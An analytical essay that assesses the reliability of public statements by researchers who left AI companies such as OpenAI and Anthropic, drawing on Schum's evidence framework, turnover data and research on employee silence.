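# Selection effects, motives and partial vantage points in accounts by departing AI staff

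## What departing AI staff say and what can distort it

Since 2023, a number of researchers and managers have left the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and have publicly explained why. Departing insiders are employees or contractors who have left an AI company or are leaving it. An account is anything they say publicly about the company, in a post, an essay, an interview, an open letter or testimony to a legislature. Reporters and lawmakers rely on these accounts because they have few other ways to learn how the companies work. But the people who speak are not a random sample of the staff, most have something to gain or lose by speaking, and each saw only part of the company.

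### Safety commitments and why outsiders need insiders

Outsiders often turn to these accounts to learn whether a company keeps its published safety promises about testing, safeguards, and the conditions for training or releasing a model. Companies gather these promises in documents called safety frameworks. Microsoft's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), tracks three dangerous capabilities (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; advanced autonomy) and includes a promise to publish information about each model's evaluations and risk classification. By July 2026, five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement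 of who decides. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers also thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development near specified danger thresholds.

Outsiders can catch a weakened promise without an insider's help by comparing two versions of a public document. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to company safety policies and violations of them. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern in which commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. Outsiders can't easily check whether staff ran the promised tests properly, or what managers said in the meeting where they approved the release. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), public transparency alone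 cannot solve this problem, because many of the relevant details are confidential for legitimate reasons and take expertise to interpret.

AI companies know the most about what their models can do and how they might fail. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes this point and compares them to tobacco companies, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public statements stressed uncertainty. Some AI companies give staff an internal channel for concerns (Microsoft's offers anonymity and protection from retaliation), but a complaint made there may never reach the public.

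### The accounts since 2023

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements between 2023 and September 2026. The somewhat longer list below also includes people who left without complaint.

- **May 2023:** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google so that he could speak freely about risk.
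- **May 2024:** Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, Leike with a post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
- **June 2024:** a group of OpenAI insiders, Daniel Kokotajlo among them, took their complaints to the press, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts.
- **October 2024:** Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on readiness for human-level AI, left the company, as Gizmodo noted in a later tally.
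- **January 2025:** Steven Adler made his exit from OpenAI public and called the labs' race a risky gamble, Fortune (2025) reported.
- **February 2026:** Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI, and two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI posted friendly farewells.
- **July 2026:** Josh Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, both of whom had led safety work at OpenAI, announced their exits within days of each other.
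- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with posts accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

A series of departures may be a reason to ask questions, but the departures alone provide no statement that anyone could test. When Heidecke's exit from OpenAI became public, a writer at Gizmodo compared leading safety there to drumming for Spinal Tap, the film band that keeps losing its drummers. The writer conceded, however, that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back its safety procedures to ship faster.

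### Four kinds of statement

Once somebody does speak, the sentences within a single account can differ a great deal in what they are able to prove.

An **observation** reports something the speaker saw, heard, read or did. A hypothetical example is "The company released the model on Tuesday and I received the test results on Thursday." A **colleague report** passes on what other people in the field or the company believe. Fortune (2026) reports one from Coxon, who warned that some people who work on AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. A **judgement on the company** sums up many events in a single verdict, as Leike's line about shiny products does. A **forecast** concerns what the company or the technology will do later.

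These kinds closely match a scheme in David Schum's *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence* (2005). Schum, who studied evidence across law, psychology and intelligence analysis, sorted testimony by how the witness would answer the question "How do you know?" The witness observed the event, heard about it from someone else (hearsay), or inferred it from other things (opinion). Judgements and forecasts are both opinion in this sense. Schum held that testimony about the future can only be opinion, because nobody can observe an event that has not happened.

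Coxon may be a good direct witness to what his colleagues told him, but he is relaying their opinion about the danger, so the reader has to assess their reasoning as well as his. Schum quotes the historian Marc Bloch, who compared anyone relying on hearsay to a man at the rear of a column, where news arrives only after passing back through the ranks.

Observations, judgements and forecasts need different checks. Documents or a second witness can confirm an observation. To assess a judgement, readers need to know the events it is based on. Until a forecast's date arrives, they can assess only the argument for it. These differences don't rank the three by value, since a senior engineer's considered judgement may be worth more than a trivial observation.

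### Sorting Sharma's letter and Hitzig's essay

Sharma headed safeguards research at Anthropic, where he had worked for about two years. On his last day, 9 February 2026, he posted a letter to colleagues; the full text is in Sharma's *Why I Left Anthropic*. Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week with a guest essay in *The New York Times*, prompted by ads appearing in ChatGPT. Her quotations below come from Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* and Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, and the description of her job comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

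| Statement | Speaker | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| He helped develop defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, "actually putting those defences into production" | Sharma | Observation of his own work |
| "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" | Sharma | Judgement on the company, resting on observations he does not describe |
| "The world is in peril" | Sharma | Judgement on the world, with a forecast folded into it |
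| She spent two years guiding safety policies and shaping how OpenAI built and priced its models | Hitzig | Observation of her own work |
| "The erosion of OpenAI's principles to maximize engagement may already be underway" | Hitzig | Judgement on the company, hedged |
| OpenAI is building an economic engine that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules" | Hitzig | Judgement on the company's incentives, in support of a forecast |

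No row contains a direct observation of a broken safety commitment or a colleague report, unless Sharma's "we" counts as speaking for his team. This absence is not evidence that the companies kept their promises, because neither Sharma nor Hitzig had set out to prove a breach. Sharma was saying goodbye to colleagues, and Hitzig was arguing against a business model.

Sharma's plainest observations favor Anthropic, since they describe safeguards that went into use. His sentence about pressures comes closest to a complaint, and he introduced it by writing that he had "repeatedly seen" how hard it is to act on one's values, which sounds like a firsthand account. But he named no decision or date. A company can face pressure without giving in to it, and he reported the same difficulty in himself and in society.

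Sharma may well know more than he wrote. In a footnote he pointed to two of his internal documents that cover the matter in more detail, and said that confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. Schum notes that a lack of evidence for something does not show that it is absent, but that a refusal to produce evidence on request can justify an inference against whoever refuses. Ordinary confidentiality rules cover many harmless documents, though, and Sharma gave no sign that Anthropic had turned down a request to release these two. The footnote is a reason to think that more specific material exists, but it leaves open whether that material would embarrass the company.

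News reports then added a trend that Sharma had not described. The Decoder, a news site, ran a headline about "declining company values", and Scripps News paraphrased him as writing that it "had become" difficult to let principles guide actions. Sharma wrote that he had seen this difficulty throughout his time at the company. Readers who know the letter only from such coverage are relying on hearsay, even though the original is public.

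Hitzig was more concrete. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented 'Archive of Human Candor' Is Dangerous* contrasted her "real and imminent" subject with Sharma's vague one. The contrast is fair, but her warning was still a forecast. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and to keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Tech Brew reported that Hitzig worried these pledges would not last. She came closest to alleging a present breach in the sentence about erosion, which she qualified with "may".

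She did not object to advertising as such, and much of her argument proposed remedies rather than giving testimony. The Decoder's summary lists three: subsidies from business customers, oversight bodies with real power over data, and data cooperatives. Her time inside OpenAI matters mainly because she had worked on how it priced its models, which makes her an informed judge of its commercial incentives. Her forecast is also easier to assess than "The world is in peril" because it could visibly turn out wrong.

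### Schum's questions about a witness

Sorting shows what kind of evidence a sentence is, but not how far to believe it. Schum divided that second problem into parts. He began with competence, which is whether the witness was in a position to observe the event and able to understand it. He then turned to credibility, using an old philosophical definition of knowledge as justified true belief. If a witness knows that an event happened, then it did happen, she got good evidence of it, and she believed that evidence. The listener has only her testimony and must work back from it to her belief, her evidence and the event. That leaves four main questions for the reader of an account.

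1. **Access:** could the witness have observed the event?
2. **Veracity:** does she believe what she is saying?
3. **Objectivity:** did she form the belief from the evidence, or because she expected or wanted it to be true?
4. **Observational sensitivity:** how good were her observations, and the conditions under which she made them?

Schum tested the three credibility questions against legal practice. He searched more than fifty treatises and found 24 questions that lawyers use to attack or support a witness, and all of them concerned veracity, objectivity or observational sensitivity.

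The answers form a chain, and *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1*, a summary of Schum's method, concludes that testimony is only as credible as its weakest link. Testimony is often less credible than that. Suppose a reader accepts that the witness had access and gives each of the three remaining links a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the one before it held. The chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. If the witness is repeating what a colleague saw, the colleague's three links must also hold, and at the same odds the chance drops to about 53 percent.

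Objectivity is the hardest of these to picture, and Schum used hearing experiments to explain it. Subjects say whether they heard a faint tone, and on some trials the experimenter plays only noise. The hit rate is the share of real tones that a subject reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of noise-only trials on which the subject reports a tone. Together, the two rates distinguish good hearing from a readiness to say yes. Similarly, two honest employees with equally good views of the same rushed release might judge it differently, one as a betrayal and the other as an ordinary deadline.

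Different distortions affect different aspects of a departing insider's credibility. Motive can undermine veracity, as when someone lies to hurt an old employer or please a new one. It probably affects objectivity more often. Someone who has just given up a job has reason to want the decision to look right, and can sincerely come to believe the worst about the employer. A warm farewell from someone who still holds company shares deserves the same scrutiny.

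A departing employee's vantage point is the part of the company's work, records and decisions that they could observe in a given job and period. A partial vantage point limits what they could see, and it can also lead them to misunderstand what they did see, as when an engineer reads one page of a long test report. Access can be narrow, and a colleague two teams away from a violation might know nothing about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists, among the employees who might know that a developer had made a false declaration, the researchers who contributed to the work and the officials who deliberated on or ordered the violation.

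Schum complained of intelligence reports in which the analyst believed a source simply because the source "had good access". Readers make the same mistake when they assume a former employee must be right about a company because she worked there. It is no better to dismiss her as disgruntled, which raises doubt about her truthfulness or objectivity but doesn't address what she was in a position to see.

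Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that it was more foreseeable than it was. It undermines objectivity after the fact. Schum accepted that a witness's belief while testifying may differ from her belief when she made the observation, and he pointed to the lawyer's usual test of asking whether she ever told anyone a different story.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people the public hears from differ from those it doesn't. It falls outside the four questions because it comes from who speaks, and it can occur even if no witness is at fault. Suppose that 100 people leave a company in a year and ten of them saw it break a commitment. If five of those ten speak, and five of the other ninety do, half of the ten accounts the public hears will describe a breach, though only one in ten leavers saw one. Confidentiality agreements could skew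 the sample the other way by silencing the people who saw the most.

How much self-selection matters depends on the claim. One well-placed and accurate witness can establish that a company released a particular model before finishing the tests it had promised, even if ninety colleagues saw nothing. But a claim that safety staff have lost confidence in their managers is about the whole group, and ten people who chose to speak out are a poor guide to what the group thinks, however honest they are.

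## How many left, how many spoke and who was heard

The significance of five alarmed accounts depends on whether they come from a team of 30 or from 1,000 people who left several companies over three years. The group the speakers come from is called the denominator. AI companies don't usually publish its size, so a reader has to piece it together from headcounts, turnover data and the occasional insider's estimate. Three filters determine which staff are heard: some leave, some of those who leave speak publicly, and the press and social media carry a few of their accounts to a wide audience.

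### All staff

Around the end of 2023, OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300, as Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Anthropic grew to roughly 940 by the end of 2024 and about 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the numbers from the company's registration filing.

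The figures for OpenAI are rougher. An organization chart from The Information, last updated in July 2026, put OpenAI's staff at about 4,500. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) gave the same figure in March and reported a plan to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Either hiring had barely started by July or one of the figures was out of date.

OpenAI grew about sixfold in under three years and Anthropic almost eighteenfold. If the same small share of staff had quit in alarm every year, the number of such departures would have grown just as fast. A run of resignations in 2026 can therefore look like a worsening trend even if the rate hasn't changed.

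Total headcount is a poor denominator for some questions, though, because it includes salespeople and recruiters who would never see a safety test and normally leaves out contractors, some of whom might.

### Those who leave

The most detailed recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British data company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes Zeki's analysis, which used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki counted research scientists, several kinds of engineer and "members of technical staff". It left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, and may have missed people with little public information about them.

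Several of the best-known speakers ran teams, so Zeki's rules may exclude them as managers. Dividing the number of famous resignations by Zeki's population would then give a meaningless fraction, because the numerator would include people left out of the denominator.

Zeki reports how many people arrive for each one who leaves. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, measured how many employees hired over the previous two years had stayed, and *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) gives the results.

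| Company | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Period of the Zeki figure | Recent hires still employed (SignalFire, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 12, falling to about 2 | second quarter of 2023; third quarter of 2026 | 78% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | 64% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 67% |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 80% |

The Zeki ratios are hard to compare across companies because DeepMind's latest figure covers a single quarter of 2026, which had not ended when Zeki compiled the data, while the other three cover all of 2025. A falling ratio also does not prove that more people are leaving, since it falls when a company hires fewer people and departures stay the same.

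Combined with headcount figures, the ratio of arrivals to departures can give a rough number of leavers. Anthropic added about 4,360 people, net of departures, between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If 22 people arrived for each one who left, the net gain was 21 people per departure, which implies about 210 leavers (4,360 divided by 21). SignalFire's figure gives a much higher estimate. If one recent hire in five leaves, the net gain is at most four people per departure, which implies about 1,100 leavers or more.

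The two estimates differ by a factor of five. This is probably in part because SignalFire's two years mostly precede Zeki's 2025 figure, and because Zeki covers only technical staff, whose turnover may differ from other employees'. OpenAI's growth from 770 to about 4,500 employees implies about 800 departures at Zeki's ratio and about 1,900 at SignalFire's. These figures are too rough for a precise percentage, but they show that the number of people who have left the two companies since late 2023 is probably at least in the high hundreds, and perhaps in the thousands.

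### Why leavers differ from stayers

Even if everyone who left spoke, they would not represent the staff. The economist Albert Hirschman gave one reason in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organization that is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave and readier to complain first. The Nigerian railways had puzzled Hirschman because they stayed bad despite competition from trucks. He reasoned that the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to trucks.

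AI researchers are in a similar position to those customers, because a good one can find another job within days. When leaving is this easy, the people who care most about whatever they think is going wrong should be the most likely to leave. If so, leavers are more critical than the average employee, and internal criticism declines as they go.

Hirschman also saw that an organization can keep harming people after they leave it. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives in a society that the public schools educate, and so has a reason to keep complaining about them. Similarly, a researcher who thinks an AI company is endangering everyone can't escape the danger by resigning, whereas one who thought the pay was too low has solved the problem by taking a better offer. This may be why safety complaints are so prominent among public accounts even if they are a minor cause of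 departures.

In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organizations become more uniform through three steps: people apply to places that seem to suit them (attraction), the organization hires those who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Leavers are therefore disproportionately people whose goals don't match the organization's.

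An employee can become a misfit because the employee changes or because the company does. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." If a company changes direction, its early hires will leave at a higher rate, and their complaints will be biased toward the old goals. These people are among the best sources on whether the company has abandoned its original purpose, but they are an unrepresentative sample for judging whether the new purpose is a bad one.

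Schneider's model casts equal doubt on reassurance from current staff, who are those left after all three steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, made a related point about his former colleagues in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He thought that majority opinion and people's incentives shaped which views seemed reasonable inside a company, so he was not surprised that each company concluded it would be good for humanity if it won the race.

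### Reasons that have little to do with safety

Three current and two former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan attributed the recent departures there to cash-heavy offers from rivals, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the attraction of shares in companies that had not yet gone public, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Zeki's researchers added that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research, including a six-month embargo on some papers. Safety is not among these reasons. Five people can't speak for everyone who left, and they may not have raised other motives for an article about competition for talent, but their answers are a reason not to assume that people who leave an AI company in large numbers are doing so in protest.

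Pay alone could explain a lot of staff movement. In 2025 some top OpenAI researchers could earn more than $10 million a year, according to Nolan's earlier article, and the company reportedly offered retention bonuses of over $2 million to keep people from joining a startup founded by its former chief scientist. Stock that may soon be worth a lot of money attracts new staff and discourages existing staff from leaving before their shares vest.

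Research freedom is harder to separate from safety. A scientist who can't publish a paper on protein folding has an ordinary professional grievance. But when Kokotajlo told Goldman about a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI, he was both complaining about research freedom and making a claim about safety.

One person may also have several reasons for leaving, such as a reorganization, a better offer and a long-standing worry about risk, and then write publicly about the worry because it mattered most or because it is the most presentable. Counting the reasons people give in public therefore tends to overstate the share of departures that safety concerns caused. It can also understate how many departing staff had such concerns, because most of those who left for money never say what else they thought.

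### The safety teams

For many questions, the right denominator is much smaller than a company's whole staff. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 remained, a loss of about 47 percent, mostly within 2024. AGI here means systems that match humans at most economically valuable work.

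Ordinary turnover would have produced a smaller loss. Nolan puts the average growth of OpenAI's research and engineering staff since 2022 at roughly 97 percent a year. With 5.7 arrivals per departure, a group of 100 growing at that rate would lose about 21 people a year. A team of 30 would therefore lose about four people in eight months, whereas Kokotajlo's figures imply a loss of 14. Even SignalFire's higher figure, a third of recent hires leaving over a period of up to two years, would mean only ten departures. If the count is right, chance is an unlikely explanation for so large an excess.

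The count came from Kokotajlo, who had himself quit the team's side of the company, and he decided who belonged to the group. He said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons for resigning, though he suspected they matched his own. He also said that the exits were not coordinated and that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Goldman's article names ten of the people who left but quotes a public complaint from only one of them, Jan Leike.

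The period matters when comparing departures. DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has 29 named authors, and 13 of them have since left the company, by Zeki's count. That is 45 percent, almost the same share as in Kokotajlo's group. But the AlphaFold2 exits are spread over about five years, so only the OpenAI departures were unusually fast.

OpenAI has since reorganized its safety work so often that nobody could easily repeat Kokotajlo's count.

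- **2024:** the company dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, after Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned. In October it moved the AGI readiness team's work into other groups as Miles Brundage left.
- **Early 2026:** OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved all seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left the company later in the year.
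- **July 2026:** the company merged safety and research under a new vice president as the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, departed, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes.

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* calls preparedness the third safety structure OpenAI has taken apart, after superalignment and AGI readiness. Adding mission alignment would make preparedness the fourth, so even a count of teams depends on which ones are included.

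A company can disband a team without anyone leaving. All seven members of OpenAI's mission alignment team kept their jobs at first, and The Next Web reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who led preparedness, is staying to work on AI systems that improve themselves. According to CTech, OpenAI spread preparedness work among existing groups, with separate teams for cybersecurity and biological risk, and its president, Greg Brockman, defended the change as a "deeper integration" of safety with model development. Spreading safety staff among product teams could put them closer to the decisions or leave them without a manager who shares their priorities, and departure figures can't show which of these happened.

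Some departing staff are fired. In October 2026, OpenAI defended its decision to fire safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust", while the researchers argued that the dismissals would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). A fair count of leavers has to include people the company pushed out, though Hirschman's theory of exit fits them badly because they did not choose to go.

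### Those who speak

No one appears to have systematically counted what people say when they leave AI companies. The existing tallies are informal. Lichtenberg's figure of at least five, for instance, combines individual resignations with an open letter that more than 1,100 employees signed. Zeki and SignalFire tracked where people worked but not what they said.

A proper count would start from a fixed list of leavers, search for a public statement from each, and classify each person by a rule written beforehand, with silence as a category. Covering a whole company would be a large job, but a small group would be manageable. A research paper's author list can serve as the denominator, as Zeki's AlphaFold2 figure shows, and a reader could look up everyone on it in an afternoon.

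Without such a count, only a rough range is possible. Two people who left Anthropic between the end of 2024 and September 2026, Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon, published widely read warnings. They make up about 1 percent of leavers if 210 people left, and about 0.2 percent if 1,100 did. Including less famous critics would raise both percentages, but it would take more than 100 of them to reach a tenth of the larger total. Most leavers say little of substance in public, whether because they are content, cautious or bound by a confidentiality agreement.

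Small percentages of large groups still produce accounts. Suppose that 1,000 people leave, and that each has a 0.2 percent chance of publishing an alarmed account whatever the company does. Some people are pessimistic about AI in general, some have misunderstood what they saw, and some have fallen out with a manager. The chance that a given leaver does not publish such an account is 0.998. If the leavers decide independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.998 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 14 percent. The chance of at least one is therefore

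1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 86%.

On these assumptions, even a company that kept every promise would have two alarmed former employees on average, and probably at least one. One resignation with a warning is therefore weak evidence by itself about a company of that size. The person's account may still be strong evidence if it includes a date, a document and a test that the company skipped.

The same arithmetic shows why people shouldn't be reassured when no one speaks publicly. Suppose that 20 people see a company break a safety commitment, and each has a 5 percent chance of saying so publicly. The chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent.

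Suppose that five alarmed accounts come from a single team of 30. If each member had the same 0.2 percent chance as before, the probability of five or more would be about one in 230 million. This shows that 0.2 percent is the wrong rate for that team, but not that the company is almost certainly guilty. The rate could be higher for at least two reasons. The company may have done something alarming, or the team may consist of people who were always more likely to sound an alarm.

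The second possibility is a serious one for safety teams, since companies hire people into them partly because they worry about AI. The answer changes sharply with the assumed rate:

| Chance that each member publishes an alarmed account whatever the company does | Chance of five or more from a team of 30 |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 1 in 230 million |
| 5% | about 1.6% |
| 10% | about 18% |

If one in ten safety researchers would leave any AI company with a public warning, five such departures from one team would be only mildly surprising. But 10 percent seems high, given how few of the researchers who left OpenAI published a complaint. At 5 percent, the five departures would still need an explanation.

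Two further adjustments weaken the case somewhat. First, people notice the most dramatic team after the fact. If the industry has 20 safety teams of this size, each with a 5 percent rate per member, the chance that at least one of them produces five alarmed accounts is about 27 percent. Second, members of one team don't decide independently, because they eat lunch together, lose the same manager in a reorganization, and can take courage from a colleague's resignation. Five accounts that trace back to one meeting are closer to one observation than to five. If the five worked on different projects and describe different events, the cluster is much harder to dismiss.

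### Those who are heard

Most public statements by departing staff reach few people beyond their colleagues and friends. Those that reach a wider audience are not a representative sample, because a friendly farewell from an unknown engineer is rarely news and a careful post about a testing procedure is hard to summarize in a headline.

Lichtenberg compared the reach of three resignation posts. Leike's, in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Sharma's, in February 2026, drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's, in September 2026, passed 100 million within days. These figures cover different lengths of time, and one user can view a post many times, but Coxon's post accounts for more than 90 percent of the combined views. People who formed their impression of departing staff from social media in 2026 mostly heard from him.

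The differences in reach don't follow seniority or obvious differences in the message. Leike had jointly led OpenAI's superalignment team, and Lichtenberg considers Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. He attributes the difference in reach partly to timing. In early 2026 American public opinion turned against data centers, and by September 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Coxon's warning reached an audience that was already suspicious of the industry.

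Lichtenberg's other explanation is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When one person voices a fear and others repeat it, the fear comes to mind more easily, so it seems more plausible and more people repeat it. Some join in because they take the number of believers as evidence, and others because disagreeing would make them look callous or foolish. The belief can keep spreading after new evidence stops coming in.

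A cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so the 100 million views are no reason to believe Coxon more than Sharma or to call Coxon's claims hysteria. A dismissal could spread the same way. If enough commentators say that a former employee is merely bitter, people who have never read the account will start to think it's obvious.

Wide sharing on social media can also make it seem that more staff agree with an account than actually do. Reposts add no witnesses, and a colleague who endorses the account counts as another witness only if they have separate knowledge of the events. Before treating a widely shared account as the view of a company's staff, a reader can trace the shares and articles back to the people who worked there and count those people, since many stories come from only one.

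## What those who stayed or left quietly think

Most people who leave an AI company never explain why in public, and most of their colleagues still work there. A quiet leaver is someone who left without saying anything of substance in public about the reasons. The company's defenders can assume she was satisfied, while its critics can assume she is afraid to talk.

An employee who leaves quietly may have been content, or never much interested in safety. She may also fear a lawsuit or a bad reference, feel loyal to her old team, own shares she doesn't want to put at risk, or believe that speaking would change nothing. One person can have several of these reasons, and only contentment counts in the company's favor.

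### Research on silence at work

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from industries such as finance, consulting and advertising. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. When asked for reasons, most people gave more than one.

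| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 who gave it |
|---|---|
| Too little experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| An organization closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking would make no difference | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |
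| An unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

Fear of retaliation ranks near the bottom, although it is often justified. Beri and Baker (2026) found retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowing cases they studied. More people worried about what their colleagues would think of them. A company could therefore drop every legal threat against its critics and still hear little from its staff.

The study was small, and its volunteers may not have been typical. The researchers recruited them from part-time MBA classes, offered them a raffle for a restaurant voucher, and told them the study was about speaking up at work, so people with a story to tell may have been more eager to take part. Many of the concerns were also minor by the standards of AI safety. One woman had kept quiet about a coworker who went to the opera for three hours during the workday. Only a fifth of the sample mentioned an ethical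 or fairness issue.

Later work supports the finding about rank. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. The researchers found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in employees' silence. If the same holds at AI companies, junior staff, including those who run the tests and see the raw results, will be the quietest.

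People seem more willing to speak up when they see outright wrongdoing, at least inside the company. In 2013 the Ethics Resource Center, an American nonprofit, surveyed about 6,400 workers. It found that 41 percent had seen misconduct in the previous year and that 63 percent of those had reported it, which leaves about 15 percent of all the workers who had seen misconduct and not reported it. The survey covered ordinary offenses such as abusive behavior and lying to employees, so the percentages can't be applied to broken safety commitments. They do show that someone who is silent in public may already have complained to a manager.

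Of the 34 people in Milliken and colleagues' study who had held something back, 26 said that coworkers knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. An employee of an internet consulting firm said, "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up." She added that many of them quit and hadn't thought speaking up would make a difference. Outsiders would have seen those departures as ordinary turnover.

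### Telling one kind of silence from another

People with different reasons for silence should behave differently when speaking becomes safer, cheaper or more useful.

| Reason for silence | What the person would probably do if circumstances changed |
|---|---|
| Contentment | Give a favorable account even when anonymous |
| Indifference | Answer questions about safety vaguely |
| Loyalty | Complain to managers or friends but still refuse reporters |
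| Fear | Talk once anonymous or legally protected |
| Money | Talk after selling the shares |
| Belief that speaking is useless | Talk when someone with the power to act, such as an investigator, asks |

Outsiders can rarely observe this in one person, but they sometimes can in a group. After May 2024, OpenAI released former staff from nondisparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. Some spoke out, but most still published nothing, so those terms can't have been the only cause of the silence. The others may have been content, or may have kept quiet for another reason in the table.

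Silence also means little from someone who had nothing to report, such as a recruiter who never saw a safety test.

### Staff who speak anonymously

Some people who seem silent have talked to reporters. AIWI started with more than 70 whistleblowing cases and narrowed them to those concerning AI safety risks or frontier AI companies. By March 2026 it had published six cases with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous sources.

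AIWI worked from public material such as news articles and congressional records. It invited the whistleblowers to review the case studies about them, though not all replied, and it did not ask the companies to comment. The case studies therefore record what insiders alleged, and readers need other sources for the companies' side.

The six named cases are an odd sample for judging today's AI companies. They include Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla. AIWI found that all six had an impact on the company, but it counted increased public scrutiny as an impact. A case that attracted no attention would also have been hard to find. An employee deciding whether to speak therefore can't use that figure to estimate her own odds of success.

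The anonymous cases cover March 2025 to February 2026. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* gives the number and type of people behind each story, from a single source to more than 30 current and former workers at xAI. At least four of the 16 cases rely partly on people outside the AI companies, such as Pentagon officials and nonprofit leaders, so the total overstates how many groups of AI staff came forward.

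The case closest to a safety commitment concerns OpenAI's testing. In April 2025, eight people familiar with the process told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut the time for safety evaluations from months to days, and that testers had worked on earlier versions of its models instead of the released ones. According to AIWI, METR, an outside organization that tests AI models, backed up their account. None of the eight would appear in a count of public critics.

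A single anonymous source can be enough if someone can check the claim. One Meta employee was the source for a Reuters story about an internal document that permitted "sensual" chatbot conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it.

Staff who speak to the press anonymously may still be identified. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI's security team is said to trace leaks by giving a news article to a custom version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The system looks for files or channels containing the published information and shows who had access to them. The Information, which broke the story in February 2026, relied on one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

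The report could discourage staff even if the tool doesn't work, because they only have to believe it might. If the tool works as described, it puts the best-placed witnesses at the greatest risk. A detail from one test report might narrow the source to six people, while a complaint about company culture could come from thousands. Anonymous accounts would then tend to become vaguer, and readers might wrongly conclude that the sources knew little.

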